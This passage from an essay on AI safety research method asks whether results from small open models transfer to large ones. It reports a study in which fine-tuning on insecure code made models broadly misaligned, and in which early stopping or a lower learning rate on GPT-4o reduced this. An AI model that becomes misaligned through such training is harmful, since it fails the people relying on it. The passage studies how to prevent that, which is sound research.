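Findings about behaviour can be useful in the same way. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their open models at intervals during fine-tuning and found that most had learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. This suggested that slower training might help GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions outsiders can't get. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the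 misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Because they tested the remedy on GPT-4o directly, they didn't have to show that it shares a mechanism with the open models.

I think this view is right about the first three claims, since a researcher can test each of them on the large model and drop it if it fails. It helps much less with the claim that a mechanism is the whole cause, or that a dangerous mechanism is absent. Researchers can learn from a small model only about the mechanisms it has, so a search guided by small models is least likely to find mechanisms that are new in the large model.
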